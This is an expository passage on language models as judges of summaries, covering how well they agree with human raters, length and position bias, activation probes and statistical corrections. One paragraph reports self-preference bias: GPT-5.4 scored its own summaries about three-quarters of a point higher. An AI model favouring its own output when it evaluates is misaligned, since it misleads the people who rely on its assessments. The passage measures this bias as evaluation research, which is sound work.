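Language models used as judges seemed likely to fix the problem with references, since they can read the source and the summary much as a rater does. G-Eval, an early method, gives the model a definition of a quality and a five-point scale, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

In the RoSE study, G-Eval with GPT-4 ranked the CNN/DailyMail systems about as well as ROUGE-1 (a tau of 0.78 against 0.79) but did worse on single summaries (0.27 against 0.47). RoSE judged summaries by how well they matched facts from the reference, which suits ROUGE. Shaib and colleagues instead used the preferences of hired proofreaders as the standard. They found that ROUGE-1 and GPT-4, which was given the raters' own instructions, each picked the proofreaders' preferred system in 78% of comparisons, while G-Eval did so in 44%.

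### Two opposite results in 2026

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether newer model judges agree with people.

The 20 volunteers in the study by Cachola and colleagues made 420 comparisons and could answer "neither". The researchers then compared the volunteers' choices with those from each automatic score. Agreement was close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha between −0.03 and 0.17 for ROUGE and other traditional scores, and between −0.18 and 0.16 for the two model judges, Prometheus-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Telling the judges about the volunteer's job and needs did not improve agreement.

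The judges also failed some simple checks. Both tended to score a summary higher for informativeness when the researchers added sentences from unrelated documents to it.

By contrast, model judges mostly agreed with raters when Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared human-written and machine-written summaries. The judges were the five models that had written the machine summaries: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The judges and the raters scored and ranked the same six summaries of each source. The table shows how often three of the judges preferred the same summary as most of the raters.

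| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

These figures are as high as the agreement between people in OpenAI's study of Reddit summaries, where two raters chose the same summary 72% of the time. The judges also agreed with the raters on the main result, choosing human-written summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the raters did.

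Some pairs were easy to judge because the human-written summaries were usually better. A judge that always preferred the human-written summary and guessed on every other pair would match the raters roughly 60% of the time. The real judges did much better, so they must also have agreed with the raters about many of the differences between models.

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect agreement. Cachola and colleagues used much weaker models as judges, and their volunteers chose summaries according to personal need, which a model can only infer. ROUGE was also at a disadvantage because there were no reference summaries, so the researchers used the titles of the retrieved papers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used some of the strongest models of early 2026 and hired only raters whose scores resembled an expert's. Such raters agree closely with one another, which makes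 their preferences easier to match. Cachola and colleagues have released their data, so others could run the stronger models on the volunteers' comparisons to see whether the model or the kind of question matters more.

### Length, position and self-preference

A judge that agrees with people on average can still be biased towards one system. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, their judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs with a winner, although the winner was on average only about 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. A new system could therefore appear to beat its rival just by writing one extra sentence.

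When the lengths were equal, position mattered more. Judges often chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries, and the position they favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed this most strongly. When the article came first, it chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%.

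*Blind to the Human Touch*, a study of over 94,000 judgments by nine small models, found that position mattered more when the machine-written summary resembled the human-written one. Zarei and colleagues found almost no such relationship, but the two summaries in each of their pairs were very similar.

Adding a tie option did not by itself make judges more consistent. In six of the eight combinations, judges who could call a tie contradicted themselves more often when the order of the summaries was swapped, partly because they would call a tie in one order and name a winner in the other. The option could change the answers even when judges rarely used it. DeepSeek-V3.1 called only one tie in 1,200 pairs, but its share of contradictory answers rose from 53% to 70%.

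When judges rated one quality at a time, Zarei and colleagues cut contradictions by 44% to 65% by having them write an analysis of each summary first and then letting them call a tie. But with this method, judges named the same winner whichever order the summaries appeared in for only 9% to 29% of pairs. They also contradicted themselves far more about informativeness (a median of 43% of pairs) than about fluency (4%). The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether the more consistent judges were closer to what people prefer.

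Model judges can also favour their own writing. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues left out each model's scores for its own summaries. When they included those scores, GPT-5.4's summaries went from 0.02 points behind the human-written ones on coherence to 0.13 ahead. Its own score was one of five in the average, so it must have favoured itself by about three-quarters of a point. The human-written summaries still led on informativeness and faithfulness.

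### When a judge's scores are on the wrong scale

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the expert-rated SummEval summaries. Agreement (alpha) between each model's score and the median expert score ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5.

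Alpha compares the scores themselves, not only their order, so it can be negative even if the judges did not prefer the less fluent summaries. If the experts mostly gave 5 and a judge mostly gave 3, alpha would be negative even if both ranked the summaries in the same order. The judges may have marked down nearly everything for missing capitals, since all the SummEval summaries are in lower case and the prompt asked for text without formatting problems. The crowd workers' alpha with the experts on fluency was also negative, at −0.39.

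Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the expert score from the model's internal activations just before it answers. They used 1,280 of the summaries for training and another 320 for testing. On fluency, alpha rose to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. The classifier usually did better than the model's own score on the other qualities, although Gemma 3's own consistency scores were closer to the experts' (0.64 against 0.56).

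The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on over a thousand expert ratings and the judge was given none. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test sets. Still, the result suggests that a team with some human ratings can get much more out of a model judge than its raw scores.

### Can a model judge replace the panel?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a formal test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters.

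On the SummEval expert ratings, five of six models passed for coherence, three for relevance and none for fluency. Only Mistral-v3 passed for consistency, though its scores hardly correlated with the experts' (0.10), while GPT-4o failed with a correlation of 0.62. This is probably because the experts gave most of the summaries close to full marks for consistency. A model that also gives nearly everything a 5 will agree with them most of the time without finding any errors. A team that relies on such a test should check that the sample contains enough bad summaries to expose a judge that always misses them.

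The test also needs at least three raters, so a team still needs a panel when it moves to a new kind of document or a new question. Once a judge has passed on similar material, a team can reasonably use it alone for large differences, such as dropping the weakest of ten versions of a system. The evidence from 2026 is too mixed to rely on a judge alone for a final claim that readers prefer one system to another, particularly when readers have different needs.

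An automatic judge can still help estimate a panel's preferences on documents the raters haven't compared. Suppose a judge compares two systems on 1,000 documents and prefers the new one on 62%. Raters judge a random 100 of these documents, one rater each, and prefer the new system on 55%, while the judge preferred it on 64% of the same 100. The judge overstates the new system's share by 9 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 documents is 62 − 9 = 53%.

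This correction is better than using the 100 human votes alone only if the judge and the raters agree often enough. If the votes are split about evenly, agreement on 75% of documents brings no gain, because the correction adds as much noise as the extra documents remove, while agreement on 84% makes the 100 human votes worth about 150. In the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, some judges agreed with the raters often enough for a gain and others didn't. The correction also doesn't make a panel of three more representative, since it adjusts the judge to match those three people's tastes.

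### Letting a judge choose what people see

A judge can also direct raters to the documents where they are most needed. Ye and colleagues built training data from two imperfect automatic scores for factual consistency, keeping only the pairs of summaries in which the same summary scored higher on both. In a preference study, the discarded pairs would be the ones to show to raters.

Researchers could, for example, run a judge on every pair in both orders and send raters the pairs where its choice changes. But they can't just add up the votes, because these pairs are not typical. Suppose a judge's choice stays the same on 400 of 500 documents and changes on the other 100, and raters compare summaries of 50 documents from each group. They prefer the new system on 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. Pooling the votes gives 52.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2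 × 45%, or 57%.

Raters need to see some of the pairs on which the judge was consistent, because a judge that always picks the longer summary is perfectly consistent. Agreement between two judges can't replace the raters' judgments, since the two can both be biased toward longer summaries.

This method is better suited to finding factual errors, because a person can check each suspected error against the source. The freelancers who checked story summaries with GPT-4's suggestions found errors that everyone else had missed, but they also accepted some suggested errors that were not real. It would be safer to have one rater look for errors before seeing the model's suggestions, and another check every error that the first rater or the model reports.
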